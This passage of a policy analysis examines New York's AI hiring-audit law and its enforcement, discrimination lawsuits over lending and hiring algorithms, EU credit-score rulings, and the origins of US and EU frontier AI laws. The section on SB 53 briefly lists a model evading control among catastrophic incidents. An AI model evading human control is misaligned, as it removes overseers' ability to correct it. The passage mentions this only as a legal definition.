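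They disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some thought an auditor who also advises a client on fixing its tool can no longer judge it impartially, as US law assumes for the auditors of public companies. Others said working closely with clients produced better data and therefore better audits. A few early audits were done by another department of the employer, on the assumption that it was independent enough.

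These people sell compliance services, so they have a commercial interest in broader laws. But several of their criticisms are about how easily an auditor could cheat, which is unlikely to help them sell those services. They also described some benefits. Clients who had denied that their tools could be biased came to accept it, and some companies wrote down for the first time what their AI systems did.

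### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues extracted the results of 116 audits from the 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All these low ratios concerned race, alone or combined with sex.

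Much of the difference between this result and the nine low ratios in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, the rate in Wright and colleagues' figures, and the chances were independent, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one ratio that low. To tell whether its tool has a problem, an employer therefore has to look at which groups have low ratios and how many people are in them.

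The quality of the data is a more serious concern. If an employer has too few past applicants for a meaningful test, the auditor may use "test data", but DCWP has set no standard for such data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and random scores cannot reveal any bias in the tool.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose ten employers use the same tool and each has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At nine, half the men and half the women advance. At the tenth, half the men but only 20% of the women do. Across all ten, 47% of women and 50% of men advance, for an impact ratio of 0.94. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.40, but it can lawfully post the 0.94 if it contributed its records to the pool. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer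 and Burlington had posted reports with what appeared to be the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue. Readers usually could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares groups at the overall median, which is often the wrong cutoff. If two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, about 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it interviews about 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, and the ratio falls to about 0.7.

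### When applicants leave the question blank

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some people, and in several it was missing for more than half.

Suppose a tool assesses 2,400 applicants (the figures are invented). Of the 1,000 who reported being men, 500 advance, and of the 1,000 who reported being women, 420 do. The reported impact ratio for women is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, which is above the four-fifths line. The other 400 applicants left the question about sex blank, and the ratio for all applicants depends on their sex and which of them advanced.

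| Assumption about the 400 | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 200 men, of whom 100 advanced, and 200 women, of whom 50 advanced | 50% | 39% | 0.78 |
| 200 men, of whom 100 advanced, and 200 women, none of whom advanced | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |
| 400 women, none of whom advanced | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 400 women, of whom 200 advanced | 50% | 44% | 0.89 |

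Adding just 51 rejected women to the known applicants would lower the ratio to below 0.8. The missing people could also make the tool look better, as the last row shows.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real audits. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate must lie in the range

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

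The lower limit assumes that everyone whose group is unknown belonged to the group in question and was turned down, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and advanced. Dividing each limit by the reported selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio, which for women in the example is 0.60 to 1.17. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate this range, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Assuming instead that the people of unknown background had the same mix of backgrounds as the others lowers the figure to 28%.

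Both percentages are based on the lowest possible ratio, so they don't estimate how many tools are biased. They show how little a reported ratio above 0.8 can prove when data on many people is missing. The researchers recommend that auditors publish such ranges, along with the selection rate of the people who did not answer. This would help, but not always by much. Suppose an audit reports that 150 of the 400 advanced. The ratio is 0.81 if all 400 were women, but 0.59 if the 150 were men and the 250 who failed were women.

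### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits, including every audit in which Gerchick and colleagues found repeated results. Neither summary gives the number of test calls, so the percentage may come from a small sample.

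The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of the published audits of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. If all 17 were real, DCWP had caught at most one in 17. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The second review measured how good the first one was, which is roughly what Kolt hoped to achieve by planting flaws in AI systems.

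Both searches covered only employers that had published something. DCWP took the 32 names from lists compiled at Cornell and by the ACLU because the city had no list of its own. The 17 possible breaches therefore provide no evidence about employers that never published an audit, which may include the worst offenders.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints on a hotline that misdirects most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. DCWP fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints, consult the city's technologists and check whether employers renew their audits each year. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why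 it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller's staff had identified.

DCWP has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm, says that in ten months as commissioner Sam Levine has brought the enforcement-minded approach he developed at the FTC, and that the agency has more money and staff. This weakens the argument that DCWP lacks the resources to look for breaches. It is less clear how much of this effort has gone into hiring tools, a small part of the agency's work. The New York City Council (2026) has also ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

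### Bad design and weak enforcement

Some of these failures would have occurred no matter how hard DCWP worked. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to report their decision. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. That would cover many minor tools. A less burdensome fix might be to make every employer that uses hiring software file a short statement saying whether the law applies to it and why. DCWP would then know how many employers claim an exemption and could check a sample.

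The lack of a central register is just as damaging and easier to correct. Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, spent hundreds of hours finding and extracting less than two years' worth of audits. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024. With a register, the agency could have seen the 12 gaps immediately and asked whether those employers had stopped using the tools or just stopped auditing them.

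The law also puts its duties on the companies that use hiring tools, when they should fall at least partly on the vendors that sell them. Groves and colleagues suggest that future laws place audit requirements on vendors too. New York may have had little choice, because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction, but a national law could reach more of them. Groves and colleagues also propose standards for auditors and a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees auditors of US public companies.

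The problems with the hotline and the reviews are failures of enforcement that DCWP could correct without a change to the law. DCWP had no way of knowing how much it was missing, which suggests that someone outside the agency should periodically repeat a sample of its checks. Such rechecks would be useful under any audit law, including one for frontier developers.

Relying on complaints fails for both reasons. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. Applicants usually learn from the notice that an employer uses a tool, so those who never received one will seldom have the details they need to report that it was missing. Better staff training won't solve this; DCWP would have to look for breaches itself, and people disagree about whether it can. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's audit,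 as Timko and Schmidt describe it, treats proactive enforcement as permitted but rarely used. They may be referring to different kinds of investigation, since anyone can read an employer's website, but finding out how much weight the employer gives a score requires access to internal records.

### What one city cannot show

Local Law 144 has built some capacity, mostly outside government. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms that had conducted audits, and several interviewees were already preparing clients for European rules on AI and online platforms. DCWP hardly used the expert help available within the city government. This is mixed evidence for the transfer claim. The hardest parts of auditing were getting data from a reluctant vendor and staying independent of the client, and anyone who audits a frontier model will face both. But if private auditors learn these skills and the city's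 regulator does not, the regulator has little expertise to pass on.

New York's experience also provides less support for "safeguards first" than it might seem to, because other legislatures can learn from the city's mistakes by reading the studies, without passing a weak hiring law of their own and spending two years finding out that it fails.

We also do not know whether the law has reduced discrimination. The published ratios come from a small and probably favourable selection of employers, and there are no comparable figures from before July 2023. Employers that stopped using these tools may have gone back to human screeners, whose bias nobody has to audit. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need hiring records from similar employers inside and outside the city, from before and after the law began. Even then, they would be measuring a law with small fines, a wide exemption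 and an agency that rarely checked compliance. A well-designed audit law with serious enforcement could do much better.

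## Court cases and enforcement

Local Law 144 lets an employer publish a very low impact ratio and keep using the tool. Lawsuits under older anti-discrimination statutes are riskier for the employer, because plaintiffs can demand internal records and a judge can order a company to change its system. Those powers might also be useful against a frontier developer, so their results against lenders, advertisers and hiring vendors are relevant.

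### The three steps of a claim

Congress wrote the steps of a disparate-impact claim into employment law in 1991. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

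Credit law followed the same pattern until July 2026. According to NCLC, the CFPB's old commentary allowed a practice with a disparate effect only if it met a legitimate business need that could not "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Federal age discrimination law is easier on defendants, because an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff cannot then win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

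The evidence gets harder to obtain at each stage. Selection rates may be enough for the first stage. The second requires proof that the model predicts something the business cares about. For the third, the plaintiff needs an alternative model to compare with the original, and usually only the defendant has the data to build one.

### Searching for a fairer model

Automated searches, which worked better than dropping inputs in the tests by Blattner and colleagues, change what the software aims for in training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A search for a fairer model instead minimises

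prediction error + λ × disparity

where λ sets how much weight the disparity gets. At λ = 0 the software produces the ordinary model. Higher values produce models with smaller gaps between groups, often at some cost in accuracy. The software needs each past applicant's race or sex, or an estimate of it, to measure the disparity during training, but the finished model does not use this information to score anyone.

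Suppose a lender receives 8,000 applications from white people and 2,000 from Black people, and approves 4,800 in total whichever model it uses. It earns $800 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. The search finds three alternatives (all figures are invented).

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
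| Current | 52% | 32% | 0.62 | 240 | $2.45 million |
| A | 51% | 36% | 0.71 | 240 | $2.45 million |
| B | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 252 | $2.38 million |
| C | 49% | 44% | 0.90 | 300 | $2.10 million |

The lender has no business reason to prefer its current model to A. Improvements like A that cost the lender nothing can exist because models that predict about equally well may still approve different people. Model C would cost the lender 14% of its profit, so the lender could plausibly argue that C does not meet its needs "as well". Model B would cost it about 3%, and it is unclear whether the law requires a lender to accept that loss.

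Regulators have run such searches themselves. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had used open-source software to produce alternatives to credit card lenders' scoring models, and that the alternatives appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The transfer claim depends on regulators acquiring this sort of skill, which lets them check for a better model themselves instead of taking a company's word that none exists.

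### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The online lending company Upstart went through such a search without a court order. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, compared loan offers for otherwise identical hypothetical borrowers and found that Upstart quoted worse terms to a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than to a New York University graduate. Upstart disputed the group's conclusions. That December, the company, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine Upstart's models as an independent monitor.

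The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a much lower rate than white applicants, and it identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap. Upstart did not accept the alternative as a viable substitute. The monitor thought a lender should consider an alternative if its accuracy was within the statistical uncertainty around the original model's accuracy. The monitorship ended without the two sides agreeing on how much loss of accuracy was acceptable.

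Lenders often measure accuracy as the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose a lender tests a model on 5,000 past borrowers, 500 of whom defaulted, and it scores 0.75. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.725 to 0.775. An alternative model that scores 0.74 is well within that interval, so under the monitor's approach the lender should consider it.

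The lender could reply that it tested both models on the same borrowers, so much of the random error cancels out. If the errors in the two results have a correlation of 0.95, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.008, so the drop of 0.01 is probably real. With a hundred times as many borrowers, the margin would shrink below 0.001, and the lender could use even a trivial difference to reject the fairer model.

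Statistical uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to what a lender can afford. A standard based on it would require the most from lenders with little data, because they have the widest intervals, and almost nothing from the largest lenders. A limit on lost profit, such as the 3% for model B, would address the business need more directly. But someone would have to choose the limit, and neither Congress nor the CFPB did.

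### What the Workday case has revealed

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023, although the employers had made the formal decisions.

Mobley's first complaint failed because it did not show how Workday could be liable. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second complaint's claims that Workday was an employment agency and its claims of intentional discrimination, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She found it plausible that software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, given the number of rejections and that some arrived within an hour of his applying and outside business hours.

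The court ruled on whether he could continue, and the number of rejections is much weaker evidence than it may seem. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, someone who sent 100 would get no offer about once in 2,700 times. But among a million people who each sent 100, nearly 400 would get no offer, and some applicants have much worse chances than others for legitimate reasons.

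In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley bring the age claim on behalf of others who had applied through Workday's AI tools. In July she added people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that used it. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) notes Workday's objection that it had deployed HiredScore only after Mobley sued. The list went to an administrator, with a deadline of 10 September, according to HR Dive. The case could therefore cover newer software than the tools that prompted it, which helps when a product is replaced before the lawsuit over it ends.

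More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination statute lets employees but not applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and that in July she refused permission for an immediate appeal. Between those rulings, she let claims under California law proceed even for people who lived and applied outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin also allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

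The California ruling may matter most for other vendors. According to lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that defends employers, in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday argued that it could not be liable if its customers were not. Lin answered that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The ruling makes it possible to sue the vendor, while New York's audit law puts its duties on employers.

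### Records that Workday says do not exist

The case has forced Workday to disclose details of its products that an applicant could hardly have learned from a rejection email. In its filings of 10 November 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday named three features that the plaintiffs challenge and explained what each does. Two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Among the employers that the plaintiffs describe, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not.

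The plaintiffs have had less success finding out whether the tools disadvantage anyone. They asked for the group membership data that Workday had used to check its models for bias, and the company replied that no such data existed. A magistrate judge accepted that answer in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a discovery order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Yet Workday told reporters in 2026 that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Both statements could be true if, for instance, the company tests other versions of its models or has its customers supply the results. A court can only order a company to hand over what it has, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

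The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's internal audit documents. Workday claimed that these were privileged, and that even the underlying data counted as its lawyers' work because the lawyers had selected it. The magistrate judge asked for further argument. If courts accept such claims, a company can keep its bias tests secret by having lawyers run them. Some companies may decide not to test at all if courts reject the claims. A statute that required the tests and specified who could see the results would avoid both problems.

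Workday now wants Lin to break up the age claim and refuse to let the plaintiffs represent four nationwide groups of applicants. It argues that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them, and that hiring managers, who made the decisions, acted differently for each job. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on the features.

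That comparison is weaker than it sounds because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, wherever they applied. To learn whether the software made a difference, someone would have to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers. The plaintiffs have the burden of producing such a comparison, and their expert declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Workday.

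Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, just over four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. If Workday wins, applicants will have to pursue their claims individually, and few people can afford expert witnesses for a dispute over a job they might not have got anyway.

### Two settlements

Companies that settle sometimes change their systems much sooner. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Earnest's underwriting model had used the average default rate at the applicant's college, and the attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and to inaccurate adverse action notices.

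The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires the company to keep an inventory of its models, test them for unfair effects, and report to the attorney general. Unlike compensation, these requirements benefit future applicants, even those who never learn of the case. However, a settlement sets no precedent for other lenders, and the public cannot tell from this one how large the disparity was or whether it has shrunk.

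Meta's change to its advertising system is easier to measure. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms used protected characteristics to choose who saw housing advertisements. The case was settled the same day. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum at the time but a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to withdraw a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that reduces disparities in who sees an advertisement.

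The new system compares the people who have already seen a housing advertisement with everyone the advertiser was trying to reach. If half of the target audience are women but women have received only 38% of the views, the variance is 12%, and the system adjusts the delivery of the remaining views to narrow the gap. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the variance to 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of the covered advertisements, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0%. An outside reviewer checked Meta's compliance, and a court could settle disputes.

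People who are never shown an advertisement for a flat do not know they missed it, so they cannot ask for a reason or appeal. The government could act without waiting for them to complain, and it required Meta to achieve a measured result rather than promise to do better. Both features would be useful against catastrophic risk, where there is also no one who knows enough to complain. But Meta shows millions of advertisements and can correct their delivery as it goes, whereas a catastrophe cannot be corrected afterwards. The target also does not measure whether anyone found a better home.

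### European rulings on credit scores

European courts have had to decide whether a credit bureau or the lender makes the automated decision behind a credit refusal. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender refused a German applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lack legal protection, because the lender would often be unable to explain the score and the credit bureau, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so. If a bank employee signs every refusal but almost always follows the score, the signature does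 not take the case outside Article 22. The score probably would not count as a decision if it were one minor consideration among several.

Lin's treatment of Workday resembles this ruling. In both cases a supplier said its customer had made the decision, and the judges looked at how much influence the supplier actually had. Whether New York's audit law applies also depends on influence, but the law leaves employers to judge that for themselves.

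The Austrian case described earlier, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), settled what explanation the applicant can demand. It also held that a company that refuses to explain a score because the method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the applicant's right and decides how much she may see. A law on frontier AI could copy this procedure for confidential disclosures, but the authority would need staff who could understand them.

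Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions closely match the present exceptions, but an important addition would allow an automated decision even if a human could have made it. At present, an applicant can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract because a bank employee could have assessed her application.

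The applicant could still ask for human intervention and contest the result, so for ordinary loans the change would weaken her right to avoid an automated decision more than her right to challenge one. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider package of data protection and privacy changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The change is not yet law, because the Council still has to agree a final text with the European Parliament.

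### The reversal in US federal policy

The American reversal goes further. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on algorithms in hiring, but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

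The CFPB then changed Regulation B. It proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments in 32 days, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed in April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July. It states that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", the older name for disparate impact in credit. A lender still breaks the law if it intentionally discriminates by using a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race or sex.

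The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statutes. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and the age discrimination statute, and both contain phrases about the effects of conduct, such as "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, a phrase the CFPB reads as referring to the lender's intent. In its view, the legislative history behind the 1977 rule cannot override the text.

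NCLC replies that the Senate and House reports show Congress modelled ECOA on employment law with the Supreme Court's first disparate-impact case in mind. Congress also amended ECOA several times over five decades without removing the effects test, and agencies under presidents of both parties applied it. In 2015, the Supreme Court gave weight to a similar history when it upheld disparate-impact claims in housing.

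That precedent helps the critics less than it might, because by then every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted such claims in housing. The appeals courts have reached no such consensus on credit. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's analysis, explains that one appeals court has assumed that ECOA allows the claims, another has expressly declined to decide, and none has clearly ruled them out. The textual argument is serious, and either side could win.

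The CFPB cannot settle the matter itself. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and are more likely to if the agency has held it consistently. HR Dive (2026) reports that in the Workday case, Lin gave weight to the employment commission's longstanding view that applicants can bring age claims. The CFPB has just abandoned a 50-year-old interpretation, so its new one will be harder to defend on grounds of consistency.

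The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, has sued in Washington to have the rule struck down. It argues that the CFPB allowed too little time for comment, did not answer the comments properly, analysed the costs and benefits inadequately and skipped a required consultation with small businesses. It also disputes the acting director's authority to issue the rule. In the suit, the alliance does not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is one of the firms representing the alliance.

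### The routes that remain

Neither the executive order nor the rule repeals a statute, so plaintiffs and states still have several ways to bring claims.

| Route | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII and the age discrimination statute | Hiring | Federal agencies have stopped supporting disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs carry the cost |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, and loans to buy, improve or maintain a home | Does not cover most car, card or student loans |
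| Private suits under ECOA | All credit | A court must reject the CFPB's reading |
| State discrimination and consumer law | Credit and hiring, depending on the state | Coverage varies, and some states require proof of intent |
| Claims of intentional discrimination | Credit and hiring | A biased model seldom comes with evidence of intent |

States may do the most to fill the gap. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of these statutes clearly cover unintended effects. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. Husch Blackwell says state attorneys general have indicated that they will keep bringing claims over such effects, and it advises lenders to keep monitoring their models. The CFPB accepts that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own results.

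Lenders must still send adverse action notices, and they may keep testing out of caution, but federal examiners no longer have a reason to check the tests. CFPB staff will also become less able to build alternative models if they stop doing so.

### Cases that nobody hears about

The cases described here became public because a determined plaintiff, a state or an advocacy group pursued them, so they are not typical. Many people never learn that an algorithm rejected them, and many who do cannot find a lawyer. Companies also settle privately. Nobody has a reliable count of the people algorithms have wrongly rejected, so the proportion who obtain a remedy is unknown.

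Even a complete list of judgments would not show how well the law works. Suppose that 1,000 lenders use unlawful models, that plaintiffs sue the 20 with the clearest evidence, and that they win 15 of the cases. The success rate in court is 75%, but only 1.5% of the unlawful models have led to a judgment against the lender. If lenders settle the strongest cases before trial, the success rate in court might be very low even though the law is working well. The threat of a suit may also persuade other lenders to fix their models, which court records would not show.

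### Remedies before the harm

None of these actions stopped a system before it had affected anyone. Upstart came closest, since it let a monitor examine its models before any court had found a violation, but it was already lending and did not adopt the monitor's alternative. Earnest and Meta changed their practices for later applicants and users, which matters a great deal when a company makes the same kind of decision thousands of times.

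Tokson and colleagues hope that lawsuits will give early warning of dangerous AI. The Workday case partly supports them, because Mobley's filing immediately alerted the public to a possible problem. But finding out whether the problem is real has taken years, during which several generations of AI models have appeared. A regulator could act on the warning sooner if it had its own power to demand records and test the system.

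Courts can also issue an injunction to prevent harm that has not yet happened. To get one against the release of a frontier model, a plaintiff would normally have to show that the release was likely to cause her serious and irreparable harm. The evidence would be in the developer's test results. Plaintiffs usually obtain such records only after their case has survived early attempts to have it dismissed, and by then the developer could have released the model.

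## What frontier AI law took from the older regimes

Lawsuits usually come too late to stop the release of a dangerous model, so public agencies need another source of early warning. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models all require developers to report to a public agency. If the transfer claim is right, the bodies that deal with credit and hiring should have supplied some of the staff, powers, tests or reporting channels behind these laws. They supplied a little in New York and hardly anything elsewhere. The laws borrowed mostly from emergency management, financial supervision, consumer protection and the developers' own policies.

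### What the laws require

California was the first of the three states to legislate. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* calls the bill "very light-touch". The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise the results of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

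SB 53 narrowly defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would not cover a hiring model that wrongly rejected a million people.

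New York requires the same frameworks and release reports as California and uses the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and it makes large developers register and pay for their own supervision. Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

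The EU's default threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Developers above it must test their models, including with adversarial methods, reduce what the AI Act calls systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them or make them withdraw a model. None of the state laws gives the state power to block a release, so a developer that discloses a serious danger and follows its own framework may still release its model.

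### Who administers them

| Law | Main administrator | What that body already did | Who deals with automated decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Disaster response and cybersecurity coordination | Civil Rights Department and state privacy agency |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) | Supervision of banks, insurers and virtual currency firms | DFS for insurers and some lenders, DCWP for hiring tools |
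| SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Disaster response and nuclear safety | Department of Human Rights |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | New in 2024, in the department that also enforces EU rules for large online platforms | Mostly national authorities, including data protection regulators |

In each state, the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

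California is the hardest case for the transfer claim. When the legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, two state agencies had just written detailed rules on automated decisions, one for hiring and one for personal data. The legislature gave neither agency a role in the new law. It sent safety reports to the Office of Emergency Services and asked the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own IT projects, to recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model.

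Choosing an emergency office over a civil rights agency is reasonable if the main concern is who responds when something goes wrong, because the emergency office, unlike the civil rights agency, already works with police, hospitals and utilities. Illinois similarly chose its emergency agency to administer its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That agency also monitors the state's nuclear plants, which gives it some knowledge of rare, very large accidents that it did not get from regulating employers.

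The EU's AI Act covers both automated decisions about individuals and general-purpose models, but under separate rules. It classes most credit scoring and hiring tools as high-risk, and national authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems. Only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives a reason for the separation. Governments could easily see the older AI systems, because a known bank or employer used each one for a known purpose. General-purpose models have almost unlimited uses, nobody fully understands why they work, and private companies keep the most advanced ones secret. Regulators can buy a car and take it apart, but they can't do that with an unreleased model. On this account, long experience of supervising particular uses does little to prepare an agency to supervise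 the model underneath.

### Where the duties came from

The central duty, to publish a safety framework and follow it, came from the AI companies' own practice. The findings of the final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, state that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did. The legislatures made this voluntary practice a legal duty, which stops companies from quietly dropping it, but they did not need to draw on credit regulation to decide what a framework should contain.

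The Assembly committee names three sources for SB 53: an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, the EU AI Act, and a report by experts the governor appointed after the veto. The experts justified public risk reports by pointing to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. They also recommended an "adverse event" system, in which developers would have to report incidents and users could do so voluntarily. The term is familiar from drug regulation.

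The deadlines are more likely to have come from data protection law. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares the Illinois incident rules to state laws on data breaches, which also require fast disclosure and specify its content. The GDPR and DFS's cybersecurity rule both give organisations 72 hours to report a breach. However, organisations send breach notices to tell people that somebody may have taken their data, not to explain a decision or let anyone challenge it. The deadlines are therefore borrowed from a neighbouring part of data protection law, not from its safeguards for individual decisions.

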